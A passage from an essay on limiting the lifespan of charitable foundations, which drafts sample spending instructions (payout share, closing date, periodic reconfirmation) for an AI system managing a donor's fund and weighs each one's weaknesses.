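Supporters of time limits also argue that the limits keep a foundation close to its founder's wishes. In the Philanthropy Roundtable's debate, Heather Higgins argues that permanent foundations drift from those wishes and come to put the growth of their assets ahead of present needs. Michael Joyce would rather fight such drift through law, culture and politics than let the government impose rigid limits. The introduction to their debate also raises the objection that any limit is arbitrary, since the preference for thirty years over seventy could equally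 justify making donors give everything away while they are alive. Wooster favours closing within 25 years of the donor's death but would leave the decision to donors.

### How the rules would read in an instruction to an AI

An owner could adapt any of these rules for an AI system. Each version needs a return clause, which names who gets the money if the instruction ends or nobody confirms it. Donors of land have long used similar clauses. For example, a donor might give a town a site for a school on the condition that the land goes back to the donor's family if the school closes.

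A payout share might read:

> Each year, spend half of what you expect the fund to earn above inflation, and never less than 3 percent of its current value, on medical research and land for my nature reserve. Do not borrow against the fund. Fees, payments to anything I own, and gifts to funds that may save the money do not count as spending. If you cannot spend a year's share well, give it to the charities on my list.

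The system has to forecast the fund's return and estimate the value of companies that have no market price. If its estimates are too low, it will spend too little, though an outside valuer could check them. Basing spending on a five-year average, as Alaska does, would reduce it further, because a fund growing at 45 percent a year is worth about two and a half times its average over the past five years. Spending a steady share each year also works badly for some purposes. In the first year, 3 percent of $1 million would buy about 12 hectares, and the woman could end up with hundreds of scattered fields instead of a reserve.

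A closing date might read:

> Spend everything by 31 December 2056. Each year from 2047, spend at least the fund's value divided by the number of years left. On the last day, give whatever remains to the charities on my list, on condition that they spend it within three years. I may change what you buy but not these dates.

The minimum would be a tenth of the fund in 2047, a ninth of what is left in 2048, and all of it in 2056. Prices could crash just before the system has to sell, as they did for Rosenwald's trustees. If an AI boom began in 2054, the charities might receive far more than they could use well in three years. The last sentence is also a weak safeguard, because the system may still agree if the woman asks in 2055 for another decade. Only a trustee with the power to refuse her could enforce the closing date.

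Periodic reconfirmation might read:

> Every third January, show me what the fund could buy today and ask whether to buy it or wait. Wait only if I answer in person and give a reason. If I have not done so within ninety days, spend the whole fund over the next five years on the reserve and medical research, and give anything left over to the charities on my list.

The money leaves the fund unless the woman decides to keep it there, which reverses the default in Norway, where parliament must vote to take money out. She could still give the same reason every three years without thinking about it, and a thief who imitated her voice well could answer for her. If she spent four months in hospital, the system might start buying land when she had good reason to wait. She could reduce that risk by naming a friend who can grant one delay of a year.

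None of these instructions will outlast her unless she also puts the same terms in a trust.
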